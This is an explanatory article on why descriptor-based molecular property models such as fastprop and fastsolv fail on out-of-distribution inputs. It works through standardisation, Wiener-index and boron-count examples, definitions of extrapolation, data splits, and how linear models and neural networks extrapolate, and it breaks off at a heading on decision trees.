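# Out-of-distribution inputs in descriptor-based machine-learning models: why extrapolation fails and what winsorising features does

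## Descriptors, standardised features and the training range

A descriptor-based model predicts a property of an object from a fixed list of numbers calculated from that object. Most examples come from chemistry, where the object is a molecule, the numbers are its atom counts, its mass and hundreds of other quantities, and the property may be a boiling point or the strength of an effect on a protein. Researchers fit the model to molecules whose property has been measured, then apply it to molecules whose property has not. If a new molecule has numbers unlike those in the training data, the model still returns a prediction that looks normal but can be badly wrong. Machine-learning researchers call an input that is unlikely under the distribution behind the training data an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. One simple and common countermeasure is winsorising, which replaces any input value beyond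 a chosen limit with the limit itself.

Chemists call a model of this kind a quantitative structure–property relationship (QSPR), or a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) where the target is a biological activity. Its inputs are descriptors. A descriptor is a number that a fixed rule computes from an object, so the same molecule always gets the same value. (The textbook definition that Moriwaki, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Mordred*, quote also admits the results of standardised experiments, but descriptors in the models below come from calculation alone.)

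The simplest descriptors are counts, such as the number of carbon atoms, rings or rotatable bonds. Others take more computation, such as the Wiener index, which Harry Wiener introduced in 1947 and showed to correlate closely with the boiling points of alkanes. The index is the sum, over all pairs of non-hydrogen atoms in a molecule, of the number of bonds on the shortest path between them. In n-butane, whose four carbons form a chain, three pairs of carbons are one bond apart, two pairs are two bonds apart and one pair is three bonds apart, so the index is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. Isobutane has the same atoms, but three of its carbons are bonded to the fourth, and its index is 9. Both molecules have four carbons, so a model that used only the carbon count would predict the same boiling point for both.

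Mordred, the software that Moriwaki and colleagues presented, calculates all of these and many more. Its *Descriptor List* has 1,826 entries, including the number of boron atoms and the number of 11-membered rings. A molecule's feature vector lists its descriptor values in a fixed order, and each position in the vector is a feature. *Evaluating Deep Learning models for predicting ALK-5 inhibition*, a study of drug-like compounds, found many Mordred descriptors redundant. A molecule with an unusual value for one of them therefore often has unusual values for dozens.

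### From feature vector to prediction: fastprop

The program fastprop is a convenient example because it is simple. Burns and Green (2025), in *Generalizable, fast, and accurate DeepQSPR with fastprop*, describe it as simply the Mordred calculator connected to a feedforward neural network. The user supplies a table of measured properties and molecules, with each molecule's structure written as a line of text called a SMILES string. The example in the 2024 preprint by Burns and Green is benzene, written C1=CC=CC=C1, with a boiling point of 80 °C among its listed properties. From the string, fastprop calculates a little over 1,600 Mordred descriptors, all those that need only the two-dimensional structure. Users can instead choose a subset of 947 that are less strongly correlated with one another.

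Next comes standardisation. For each descriptor, fastprop takes the mean m and the standard deviation s over the training molecules and replaces every value x by the standardised value

z = (x − m) / s.

Every standardised feature has mean 0 and variance 1 over the training set, so a molecule with z = 2 on a feature lies two training standard deviations above that feature's training mean.

Descriptors are standardised because their scales differ. In a raw feature vector, a Wiener index in the thousands may sit beside a ring count of 1, and neural networks train poorly on inputs of such different magnitudes. *QSAR Models for Predicting the Antioxidant Potential of Chemical Substances* standardises Mordred descriptors in the same way, with the stated aim of having each contribute equally to the model. This is broadly true of the training set but need not be true of a new molecule, because m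 and s stay fixed. *Scaling inputs and outputs*, from the documentation of Chemprop, another property-prediction program, describes the usual routine of fitting the scaler to the training data, saving it with the model and applying it automatically to later inputs. This scaling does not limit z, so a later input can have a z far from any value that occurred in training.

Some descriptors are undefined for some molecules. Moriwaki and colleagues mention that certain autocorrelation descriptors, which combine the properties of atoms a given number of bonds apart, do not exist for small molecules. Pentane, for example, has no two atoms eight bonds apart, so there is nothing to average at that distance. fastprop sets a missing feature to 0 after standardisation, which is equivalent to using the training mean. This is a sensible default, but when a descriptor is undefined because the molecule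 is unusual, it makes the molecule look average on that feature.

The standardised vector then goes into the network. A feedforward network consists of layers of simple units, and *Machine Learning Small Molecule Properties in Drug Discovery* (2023), a review of such models, gives the general formula for what they compute as

y = σ(xW + b),

where x is the input, W a set of weights, b a bias and σ an activation function. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before, adds its bias and applies σ. In fastprop σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The default network has two hidden layers of 1,800 units each, followed by an output that gives the prediction. With 1,613 descriptors going in, that comes to roughly 6.1 million adjustable weights and biases, and Burns and Green fitted a network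 of this type to as few as 44 molecules. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training molecules. Since fastprop rescales the target property as well, the last step is to convert the network's output back into the original units.

One further step winsorises the standardised inputs. The current fastprop documentation, *Molecular Property Prediction with mordredcommunity*, lists it as an option that is off by default.

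Other models can replace the network without any change to the earlier steps. Linear regression predicts b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, with one weight per feature, chosen to minimise the squared error on the training data. Burns and Green used such a model as their baseline, and for a long time QSPR researchers used little else, partly because a chemist can interpret the weights. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold (is the carbon count above 8?), and predicts the average property of the training molecules with the same results. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each built with some randomness in its choice of data or features.

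All of these models use fixed descriptors, which are computed by rules set before anyone looks at the property being predicted. The main alternative is a learned representation. *Chemprop v2* (2025) implements a well-known example, a message-passing network. It starts from basic facts about each atom and bond, passes information along the bonds, and combines the result into a vector whose meaning training adjusts to suit the target. This is more flexible but needs more data, since the network has to learn from the training set what a descriptor would have supplied. Burns and Green cite the original Chemprop paper as finding linear models about on par with Chemprop on sets of fewer than 1,000 molecules. More recent work combines the two approaches. Burns, Zalte and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors*, first trained a message-passing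 network to predict the Mordred descriptors of a million molecules and then fine-tuned it on each task. The resulting model was best, or statistically tied for best, on 75% of one suite of 28 benchmarks. The figure was 68% for a random forest on fixed fingerprints (vectors that record which substructures a molecule contains) and descriptors, and 32% for Chemprop trained from scratch. Fixed descriptors are therefore still useful, at least for data sets of the size that chemists usually have.

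### Growth with size

The training range of a feature is the interval from its smallest to its largest value in the training data. A new molecule's value can fall just outside this range or very far outside it, depending as much on the descriptor as on the molecule.

Straight-chain alkanes make this easy to see, because the Wiener index of a chain has a simple formula. In a chain of n carbons there are n − 1 pairs of carbons one bond apart, n − 2 pairs two bonds apart, and in general n − d pairs at distance d. Summing d(n − d) over all distances from 1 to n − 1 gives

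W = (n³ − n) / 6.

For n = 4 this is 10, the value given above for n-butane. The carbon count grows linearly with chain length, and the Wiener index grows roughly as the cube of chain length.

Suppose the training set consists of eleven molecules, one chain of each length from 5 to 15 carbons. The carbon count has a training range of 5 to 15, a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16 (the population formula, dividing by 11). The Wiener index has a training range of 20 to 560, a mean of 215 and a standard deviation of 173. A third descriptor from Mordred's list, the average mass per atom with hydrogens included, hardly depends on size, because adding a CH₂ group to a long chain adds three atoms whose mean mass is close to the chain's average.

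| Carbons in chain | Wiener index | z, carbon count | z, Wiener index | z, average mass per atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (shortest in training) | 20 | −1.6 | −1.1 | −2.1 |
| 10 | 165 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 15 (longest in training) | 560 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1,330 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 4,495 | 6.3 | 24.8 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 35,990 | 15.8 | 207 | 2.5 |

A chain of 30 carbons is twice as long as the longest in the training set. Its average mass per atom is slightly outside the training range, with an unremarkable z-score of 2.1. Its carbon count has a z-score of 6.3, and its Wiener index is nearly 25 standard deviations from the mean, although the molecule is not chemically unusual. Doubling the chain length again multiplies the Wiener index z-score by about eight.

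The exact z-values depend on the training set. A few long chains in it would increase the standard deviation and make the z-values smaller. The ordering of the descriptors, however, carries over to real data. For a large enough molecule, a descriptor that grows with a higher power of size will have a larger z-value than one that grows in proportion to size, and a descriptor that averages over atoms will usually stay close to the training mean. Mordred includes many descriptors that grow with size and many that average over atoms. For example, many of its autocorrelation descriptors come in summed and averaged versions.

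The software also sets no practical limit on molecular size. Moriwaki and colleagues designed Mordred to handle molecules as large as maitotoxin, a natural toxin with a molecular weight of 3,422, and report that it calculates all of maitotoxin's descriptors in an acceptable time. A model trained on drug-sized molecules would receive a complete feature vector for maitotoxin, with no error message to indicate a problem.

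### Rarity

Even a modest feature value can have a very large z if the feature is almost always 0 in the training data. Such a feature has a tiny standard deviation, and standardising divides by it.

Take the number of boron atoms, and suppose that in a training set of 1,000 molecules one contains a single boron atom and the other 999 contain none. The mean is 0.001. For a feature that equals 1 in a fraction p of the molecules and 0 in the rest, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which here is about 0.0316. A new molecule with five boron atoms then has

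z = (5 − 0.001) / 0.0316 ≈ 158.

That is far beyond the 24.8 of the 30-carbon chain, with only four more boron atoms than the training data contain. For small p the formula is close to x/√p, so a rarer feature gives a larger z for the same count. Collecting more data does not necessarily help. If the set grew to 100,000 molecules and still included only one with boron, the same five atoms would give a z of about 1,580.

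Burns and Green warn that descriptors often have "enormous outliers exacerbated with re-scaling". Standardising the boron count, for example, turns a raw value of 5 into an input of 158. Standardisation shrinks the Wiener index from 4,495 to 24.8, but the value is still extreme because the index grows so fast.

The boron example also shows that a value can have a large z and still lie inside the training range. The one training molecule that contains boron has a z of 31.6, higher than that of the 30-carbon chain on the Wiener index, yet it is inside the range by definition. In a training set of N molecules, every training value has a z between −√(N − 1) and √(N − 1). A feature with a single 1 among zeros reaches the upper limit exactly, which here is √999, or 31.6. For the eleven chains of the previous example, the limit is 3.16. A z beyond these limits therefore proves that a value lies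 outside the training range, but if z is within them, the value has to be compared with the actual minimum and maximum.

If no training molecule contains boron, the standard deviation is 0 and the formula for z divides by zero. According to its documentation, fastprop assigns zero to features that never vary. This avoids the division by zero, but the fitted network then holds no information about how boron affects the property.

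## What it means for an input to be outside the training data

The molecules in the boron and alkane examples had an extreme value on a single feature. That is the easiest way for an input to be "outside the training data", but researchers also use the phrase in several other senses, and a molecule can be outside in one sense but not in another.

### Range, hull, density and distribution

The simplest test compares each feature value of an input with that feature's training range. The inputs within range on every feature make up the training box, which is a rectangle for two features and an ordinary box for three. Checking an input against the box requires only the stored minimum and maximum of each feature.

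The convex hull fits the data more tightly than the box. It is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull lies inside the box, so an input outside the box is also outside the hull, but the corners of the box are usually outside the hull too. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction inside the hull or on its boundary, and extrapolation as prediction anywhere else. Other authors apply these terms to other regions, so a claim about extrapolation is hard to interpret without knowing which region is meant.

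An input can lie inside the hull with no training point near it. Defining out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by density covers this case. An input x is OOD when p(x), the probability density of the distribution that produced the training data, falls below some threshold. This is the standard meaning of OOD, but it is harder to apply because nobody knows p exactly and the threshold has to be chosen. Density also depends on how the features are scaled. For example, taking the logarithm of the Wiener index brings the values for large molecules closer together, which can move a molecule from a sparse region to a dense one, although it never moves a value into or out of its training range.

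Distribution shift is a property of a collection of inputs. Suppose half the training molecules are small and half are large, but 95% of the molecules in a company's library are large. No single molecule in the library has to be unusual, but the model's average error on the library will move towards its error on large molecules. One strange molecule does not prove a shift, because any distribution occasionally produces one.

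The relation between input and output can shift too. The joint distribution of inputs x and properties y factors as

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

In covariate shift, only P(x) changes because new kinds of molecule appear, but molecules with given descriptors still have the same spread of property values. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, for instance if a laboratory starts to measure solubility at a higher temperature and the model has no temperature input. Each molecule's descriptors stay the same while its measured value changes, so no check on the inputs can reveal the problem. Concept shift can occur even though the laws of chemistry are constant, because descriptors omit factors that affect the property and can differ between data sets.

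Another definition is based on the output rather than the inputs. Takashige, Suzumura and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Supervised Pretraining Good for Extrapolation in Molecular Property Prediction?*, count a molecule as extrapolation if its true property value lies below the training minimum or above the training maximum. Their graph-based network, trained to predict an electronic energy gap, had a mean absolute error of 0.091 within the training range and 0.692 outside it, where its predictions rarely exceeded a certain level. Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *BOOM*, hold out the molecules whose property values are rarest in the data set. Across ten properties, their best model's average error was three times as large on those molecules as on ordinary ones.

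The output definition suits the search for record-breaking materials, but users cannot rely on it for a warning because they do not know a new molecule's true property. It may also classify a molecule differently from the input definitions, since a very large molecule can have an unremarkable solubility and a molecule with ordinary descriptors can have an extreme one.

### Cases on which the definitions disagree

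Suppose a training set combines small fragments, all below 200 daltons, with drugs, all above 400. A molecule of 300 daltons is inside the training range for mass and, if mass is the only feature, inside the hull as well, even though the training set contains no molecules of similar mass. The prediction may still be good if the property changes smoothly with mass, but neither the range nor the hull reveals that the model is filling a gap.

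Correlated features leave a different kind of gap, because an input can be within the training range of every feature and still combine their values in a way the training data does not. Take two standardised features with a correlation of 0.95 and a bell-shaped (normal) joint distribution. A new molecule with z = 2 on one and z = −2 on the other is well within both ranges for any training set of reasonable size, but the density at (2, −2) is lower than at (2, 2) by a factor of about 10³⁴. Carbon tetraiodide, for example, has five atoms and a mass of 520 daltons. A varied training set may well contain other five-atom molecules and other molecules of that mass, but is unlikely to contain another molecule with both properties. If the descriptors include average mass per atom, carbon tetraiodide has a value of 104, which is outside the training range. An unusual combination therefore falls outside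 the box formed by the training ranges only if some descriptor happens to express it.

The hardest case is a new molecule whose descriptors are all ordinary. Many descriptors ignore chirality, the difference between a molecule and its mirror image, and other differences in the spatial arrangement of atoms, so two stereoisomers, which differ only in that arrangement, can have identical feature vectors. *SC3*, a solubility benchmark (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026), compares published measurements for such pairs in the same solvent at the same temperature. The median difference was 1.31 log units, or a factor of about 20, for two stereoisomers of brassinolide, a plant hormone, and 0.43 log units for the two mirror-image forms of tryptophan. The cause may be different crystal forms or mislabelled samples. In either case, a model trained on one of the pair using such descriptors will give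 the same prediction for the other, and no definition based on those descriptors can identify the second molecule as outside the training data.

| New input | Outside a training range? | Outside the hull? | In a low-density region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-carbon chain, with training chains of 5 to 15 | yes | yes | yes |
| 300-dalton molecule in the gap, mass the only feature | no | no | yes |
| z = 2 and z = −2 on two features with correlation 0.95 | no | almost certainly | yes |
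| Stereoisomer with the feature vector of a common type of training molecule | no | no | no |

### Ordinary molecules outside the training box

With many features, the training box has the opposite fault as well: it excludes molecules that are not unusual at all. Take one continuous feature, n training molecules and a new molecule from the same distribution. The n + 1 values are interchangeable, so the new one has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of being the largest and the same probability of being the smallest. It therefore leaves the training range with probability

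2 / (n + 1),

whatever the shape of the distribution. For 1,000 training molecules this is about 0.2%, which sounds negligible. But fastprop uses about 1,613 descriptors, and expected numbers add up across features even when the features are correlated. An ordinary new molecule is expected to leave

1,613 × 2 / 1,001 ≈ 3.2

training ranges. If the features were independent, the probability of leaving none would be (999/1,001)¹⁶¹³, or about 4%. The other 96% of perfectly ordinary molecules would be outside the training box.

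Correlation between features changes how these exits are distributed across molecules. Suppose the 1,613 features formed 16 groups of about 100, with all the features in a group rising and falling together. The average would still be 3.2 exits per molecule, but about 97% of new molecules would be in range on every feature, and most of the rest would be out of range on about 100 features at once. Real descriptor sets have many redundant features and fall somewhere between this case and fully independent features. The average of 3.2 is an upper limit for new molecules from the same distribution, because many descriptors are counts, and a molecule that ties with the largest training count is still in range.

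An ordinary new molecule has more exits when the training set is small. The same formula gives about 72 exits with 44 training molecules and 0.03 with 100,000.

Being outside the box is therefore weak evidence of trouble, and the distance outside it matters more. If a feature is normally distributed and there are 1,000 training molecules, a new molecule that exceeds the training maximum does so by roughly 0.3 standard deviations on average. The 30-carbon chain exceeded the training maximum of the Wiener index by almost 23 standard deviations.

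### The convex hull in high dimensions

The convex hull is an even stricter test. A thousand training points span at most 999 dimensions, so in a space of 1,613 continuous features they lie in a flat slice, and a new molecule almost never falls exactly on that slice. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is useless once the features outnumber the training points.

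Collecting more molecules does not solve this. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi on points spread uniformly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N others tends to 0 if N is smaller than

2^(d/2) / d.

At d = 100 this is about 11 trillion, and at d = 1,613 it has 240 digits. Real data are not spread uniformly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three collections of images. They passed the images through a trained network, picked some of its 512 output features at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90–95% with 10 features, 21–52% with 20 and at most 14% with 30, although one of the collections had a million training images.

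A new input can fall outside the hull of the training data even when the data vary in only a few ways. The straight-chain alkanes, for example, vary only in length. If we remove the 10-carbon chain from the eleven training chains of 5 to 15 carbons, and use carbon count and Wiener index as the features, the remaining ten points lie on a curve that bends upwards. Halfway between the chains of 9 and 11 carbons, whose Wiener indices are 120 and 220, the lower edge of the hull is at 170. The 10-carbon chain has an index of 165, so it is outside the hull, even though it sits between two training molecules that differ from it by only one carbon each. Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale in their simulations. The chance that a new point falls inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and that dimension can be very high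 even when the data lie on a single curve.

They conclude that almost every prediction in high dimension is extrapolation in the hull sense. Since image classifiers nevertheless work well, being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a prediction will be good. The result does not show that models work well on inputs far from their training data, because the test images came from the same distribution as the training images and the 10-carbon chain is a mild extrapolation. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) illustrates the difference between being outside the hull and being far from it by shuffling the pixels of a set of photographs. Both the real test images and the shuffled ones fall outside their training hulls, but the real ones are much closer.

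Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric result but disputes the conclusion that networks extrapolate. He compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of several image classifiers and found that 8, or even 4, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In this smaller space, most test images were inside the hull of the training data, but their closeness to training images still tracked accuracy better than whether they were inside the hull. Both sides therefore doubt that the hull is a good guide to performance, and for a descriptor model with 1,613 inputs, a hull test would reject nearly every new input.

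### Imitating new molecules with data splits

Researchers rarely have a batch of new molecules with measured properties, so they imitate one by holding back part of their data. How they choose that part in effect defines OOD. *Using Deep Graph Neural Networks Improves Physics-Based Hydration Free Energy Predictions*, for example, holds back the 80 molecules with the most extreme property values in one test and molecules with unfamiliar frameworks in another. *Refined ADME Profiles for ATC Drug Classes* holds back molecules in low-density regions, meaning those far from their nearest neighbour in descriptor space.

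The scaffold split is the most common alternative to a random split. A molecule's scaffold is its rings and the links between them, without the side chains, and all molecules with the same scaffold go to the same side of the split. A test molecule can still closely resemble a training molecule, because similar molecules can have different scaffolds. Toluene and 3-methylpyridine, for example, have different scaffolds, although they differ only in that a nitrogen atom replaces one CH group in the ring.

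Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, measured how much the choice matters. They tested 14 models on eight data sets of about 5,000 to 13,000 molecules, each labelled for a yes-or-no property such as whether the molecule blocks hERG, a potassium channel in the heart. They split the data in ten ways and, for each split, compared performance on the OOD molecules with performance on a random sample held back from the remaining data. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the average loss of ROC-AUC for five of the splits, including the random reference split.

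| Split | Molecules held back as OOD | Loss, range over eight data sets | Loss on hERG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random sample | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Scaffold | those with scaffolds absent from training | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Molecular weight | the heaviest 20% | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.11 |
| UMAP clustering | whole clusters of similar molecules | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Lo-Hi | those with no close relative in training | −0.08 to 0.23 | 0.22 |

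On the hERG data, the models appear to generalise well under a scaffold split but fail seriously under a cluster split. Fooladi and colleagues attribute the mildness of the scaffold split to its small groups. Each scaffold covers only 1.93 molecules on average, so close relatives still end up in both the training and test sets. Across models, the correlation between performance on ordinary and OOD molecules was about 0.9 under scaffold splitting, but only about 0.4 under the cluster-based splits. Picking the model with the best ordinary test score is therefore reasonable if the new molecules only have new scaffolds, but much riskier if they come from a new cluster.

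The molecular-weight split comes closest of these to leaving the training box, since the held-back molecules are heavier than the rest. However, its fairly modest losses are poor evidence about descriptor models, because the classical models in the comparison used fingerprints, in which every feature is 0 or 1. A heavier molecule cannot push a fingerprint feature above 1, whereas a descriptor such as the Wiener index has no upper limit.

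### fastsolv on unseen solutes

In *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty*, Attia, Burns and colleagues (2025) built fastsolv, a descriptor-based solubility model, from fastprop. Its inputs are the temperature and the descriptors of the solute (the substance that dissolves) and the solvent. The model deliberately limits the effect of temperature above about 350 K. It predicts log S, the base-10 logarithm of the solubility in moles per litre. Before training, the researchers removed every solute that also appeared in either of two test sets, SolProp and Leeds, so that the model would be tested on new solutes.

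The root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 0.83 log units on SolProp and 0.95 on Leeds, or factors of about 7 and 9 in solubility. An earlier model had errors of 1.43 and 2.16 on the same sets. Attia and colleagues call their test extrapolation, which is accurate in the sense that the model has never seen these solutes. But a new solute can have ordinary descriptors, and many of these solutes may lie in dense regions of the training data, so the scores mix OOD inputs with ordinary ones.

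A fair baseline for these errors would be the model's error on new solutes from the same source as its training data. The errors are four times the model's RMSE of 0.22, but that comparison is unfair because the 0.22 covers the training and validation data together, and 95% of the data went into training.

Measurement noise also limits what the test scores can show. Attia and colleagues found 34 cases in which different sources had measured the same solute in the same solvent at the same temperature. They estimated the disagreement at an RMSE of 0.75 and concluded that fastsolv was close to the best score the test data allow. *SC3* used 481 solute–solvent pairs with several independent sources and, after leaving out the least reliable sources, estimated an average disagreement of 0.106, or 0.182 as an RMSE. If noise and model error are independent, their squares add up, so a total RMSE of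 0.83 implies a model error of 0.36 with noise of 0.75, or 0.81 with noise of 0.18. The *SC3* estimate uses far more data, but those data are cleaner than the two test sets, so the true model error probably lies between these figures.

*SC3* also comes closer to a fair baseline. In its tests, a version of fastsolv with a different descriptor set had an RMSE of 0.471 on new combinations of solutes and solvents that it had usually seen separately. On 148 solutes absent from training, its error was 0.693, averaged over solvents. The two measures are not identical, but they suggest a much smaller increase in error for new solutes than the jump from 0.22 to 0.83. Fastsolv was slightly ahead of the tree-based models on familiar solutes, but on unseen ones the best tree-based model did better, with an error of 0.561. *SC3* uses the label "OOD" only for a third test, with unseen solvents.

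In *DISSOLVR*, a second benchmark from the same group, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) repeated the Leeds test. Their retrained fastsolv had an RMSE of 0.887, almost level with the 0.880 of their own tree-based model. They also gave that model's descriptors to a random forest and a plain neural network. On unseen solvents, the network's errors were 0.84 and 1.06 in two versions of the test, worse than the forest's but of the same order. On the unseen solutes of the Leeds set, the forest's error was 1.05 and the network's was 6.3, equivalent to a factor of two million in solubility. A few wildly wrong predictions can produce an RMSE that large, and the forest made none on the same molecules.

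## How linear models, neural networks, trees and kernel methods extrapolate

The random forest and the neural network in the Leeds test used the same descriptors, so the gap between their errors came from the models themselves. Any reasonable model has to follow the data close to its training points, but farther out, where no data constrain it, its predictions depend mostly on its formula. For most model families, a few lines of algebra are enough to work out what that formula does.

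### Linear regression

A linear model predicts b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, which changes at a constant rate in every direction and has no upper or lower limit. If the true relation is also linear, the prediction can be wrong only because noise in the training data has made the weights slightly wrong, but a small error in a weight becomes a large error in the prediction when the corresponding z is large.

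Take one standardised feature and n training molecules whose measurements have independent noise of variance σ². The estimates of b and w are then uncorrelated, and each has variance σ²/n. The prediction b + wz therefore has variance

Var(ŷ) = (σ²/n)(1 + z²).

Far from the mean, the standard error grows in proportion to the distance. With 1,000 training molecules, it is 0.07σ at z = 2 and 0.78σ at z = 24.8, the 30-carbon chain's value on the Wiener index. The second error is eleven times the first but still smaller than the noise in a single measurement. Extrapolating on one well-measured feature is therefore fairly safe if the true relationship is linear.

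Correlated features are much less safe. With several features, z² in the formula becomes

D² = zᵀR⁻¹z,

where z is now the vector of standardised values and R is the matrix of correlations between the features. D is the Mahalanobis distance from the training mean. (Var(ŷ)/σ² is the leverage, which chemists also use to detect unusual inputs.) For two features with correlation ρ, an input (a, a) has D² = 2a²/(1 + ρ), and an input (a, −a) has D² = 2a²/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.95 the second is 39 times as large. Training molecules with high values on one feature nearly always have high values on the other, so they reveal the sum of the two weights accurately and say very little about the difference.

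Across the eleven training alkanes, which have 5 to 15 carbons, the carbon count and the Wiener index have a correlation of 0.97. Suppose the true property rises by one unit per standard deviation of carbon count and does not depend on the Wiener index, so the correct weights on the standardised features are 1 and 0. A model with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 differs from the correct one by at most 0.23 units on any training chain, because the errors from the two weights nearly cancel. Noise of about 0.4 units per measurement is enough to make weight errors of this size typical. The 30-carbon chain has z-scores of 6.3 and 24.8, so the errors no longer cancel. The correct model predicts 6.3, and the other predicts −2.9.

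For the 30-carbon chain, the variance formula gives a standard error of 1.9σ if the model uses only the carbon count and 22σ if it uses both features. The second descriptor makes the extrapolation more than ten times as uncertain, although it adds almost no information about the training chains.

If the descriptors outnumber the molecules, as they easily can with a full Mordred vector, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data equally well. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which selects a single set of weights and lowers the variance. Its predictions still change linearly with each descriptor, without limit.

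### Neural networks

A ReLU network computes a linear function as long as none of its units switches between zero and a positive output, because it then only multiplies by constants and adds. The input space therefore divides into regions, with one linear formula in each. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 with networks of twelve hidden units, which allow at most twelve bends. Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 barely changed the number of bends in use but cut the error by a factor of about eight, because training placed the bends better.

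The training loss does not reward bends outside the data. There are also only finitely many linear regions, so a straight path away from the data eventually enters one it never leaves, and the prediction is exactly linear from then on. This argument does not establish how far along the path that happens.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly a ReLU network's predictions become linear. As the input tv moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and the difference between them shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers two-layer networks trained on squared error by gradient descent, in the idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps (the neural tangent kernel regime). They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight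 lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range. The fits always had an R² above 0.99, and the predictions became linear almost immediately outside that range. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the mean and negative for anything worse.)

With standardised descriptors, the origin is the training mean, and moving outward from it along a ray multiplies all of a molecule's deviations from the mean by the same factor. A prediction that is linear in the descriptors can still be nonlinear in the size of the molecule. If it is linear in the Wiener index, for example, it is roughly cubic in chain length.

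Linear continuation is harmless when the true relationship is also nearly linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated linear targets well but failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. Even for a linear target, their proof requires training data in every direction from the origin. When they held one feature constant in training, or allowed it only positive values, the networks extrapolated the same linear target badly. This condition is hard to meet with correlated descriptors. If two descriptors have a correlation of 0.97, the training data contain almost no examples where one is high and the other is low, which is a problem for both networks and linear regression. Xu and colleagues note that networks need more than linear regression does, since linear regression can recover its weights without data on both sides of the origin.

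Now suppose that a property rises by 0.3 units per standard deviation of the Wiener index up to z = 2, the edge of the training range for the eleven chains, and is constant from there on. A model that has seen only the rising part continues it. At z = 24.8 its error is

0.3 × (24.8 − 2) ≈ 6.8 units.

If the software has also standardised the property, as fastprop does, the prediction is wrong by nearly seven standard deviations of the property. The same slope on the boron count contributes 47 units for the molecule with z = 158. A slope of 0.3 is not unusual, and errors from redundant descriptors can add up when those descriptors all go out of range at once.

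A ReLU network can be constant outside the range of its training data. In *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, Hong and Kratsios (2024) construct a ReLU network with a one-dimensional input that passes through any finite set of points and is constant beyond the first and last of them. Ordinary training does not usually produce such a network.

Many newer networks use a smooth activation called GELU instead of ReLU. A single GELU unit is close to linear for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network usually diverges on both sides of its training range, because some of its units have positive input weights and others negative. In a network of 64 GELU units that they trained on x² between −3 and 3, 34 units had a positive input weight and 30 had a negative one. The first group determines the output at large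 positive x and the second at large negative x, and each produces a straight line. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000. Of the 15 networks they trained with different widths and starting points, 14 diverged on both sides. The other had only positive input weights.

Networks with a last hidden layer of sigmoid units stay bounded, because each unit levels off in both directions. Their output can still level off outside the range of the training values. A sigmoid network trained on the same part of x² levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest training value was 9.

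Layer normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to mean 0 and variance 1 for each input separately. This has a similar effect because it discards most of the information about the input's magnitude. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in the infinite-width limit a single such layer keeps the expected prediction bounded for every input. Without one, the expected prediction grows without bound for some training sets.

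They also tested ordinary networks on a data set of 45,730 proteins, using nine physicochemical features to predict a measure of structural deviation. They trained the models on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On held-back proteins of that size, every model had an R² between 0.58 and 0.61. On larger proteins, the networks with layer normalisation scored 0.50, the plain network 0.31 and XGBoost, a popular tree method, 0.27. R² therefore fell by about the same amount for the plain network and the trees, although they fail in opposite ways. Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded prediction is not necessarily correct, and that on some data sets continuing the trend would be better.

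Results from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, seem to contradict the linear theorem. The team tested image and text networks on eight data sets with shifts such as added noise or drawings in place of photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended towards a constant, close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. Their explanation is that training tunes the weights to the patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal fades from layer to layer until the biases determine the output.

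The two results probably describe different kinds of unfamiliar input. The pixel values of a noisy photograph stay within a fixed range, and the theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues also covers only inputs of limited magnitude, whereas an extreme descriptor has a large value. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(λx) = λf(x) for every positive λ, so multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the prediction by 100, even if the original signal was weak. The linear theorem is therefore the better guide for a descriptor model without normalisation, at least when the input is unusual because of its magnitude.

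### Decision trees and their ensembles

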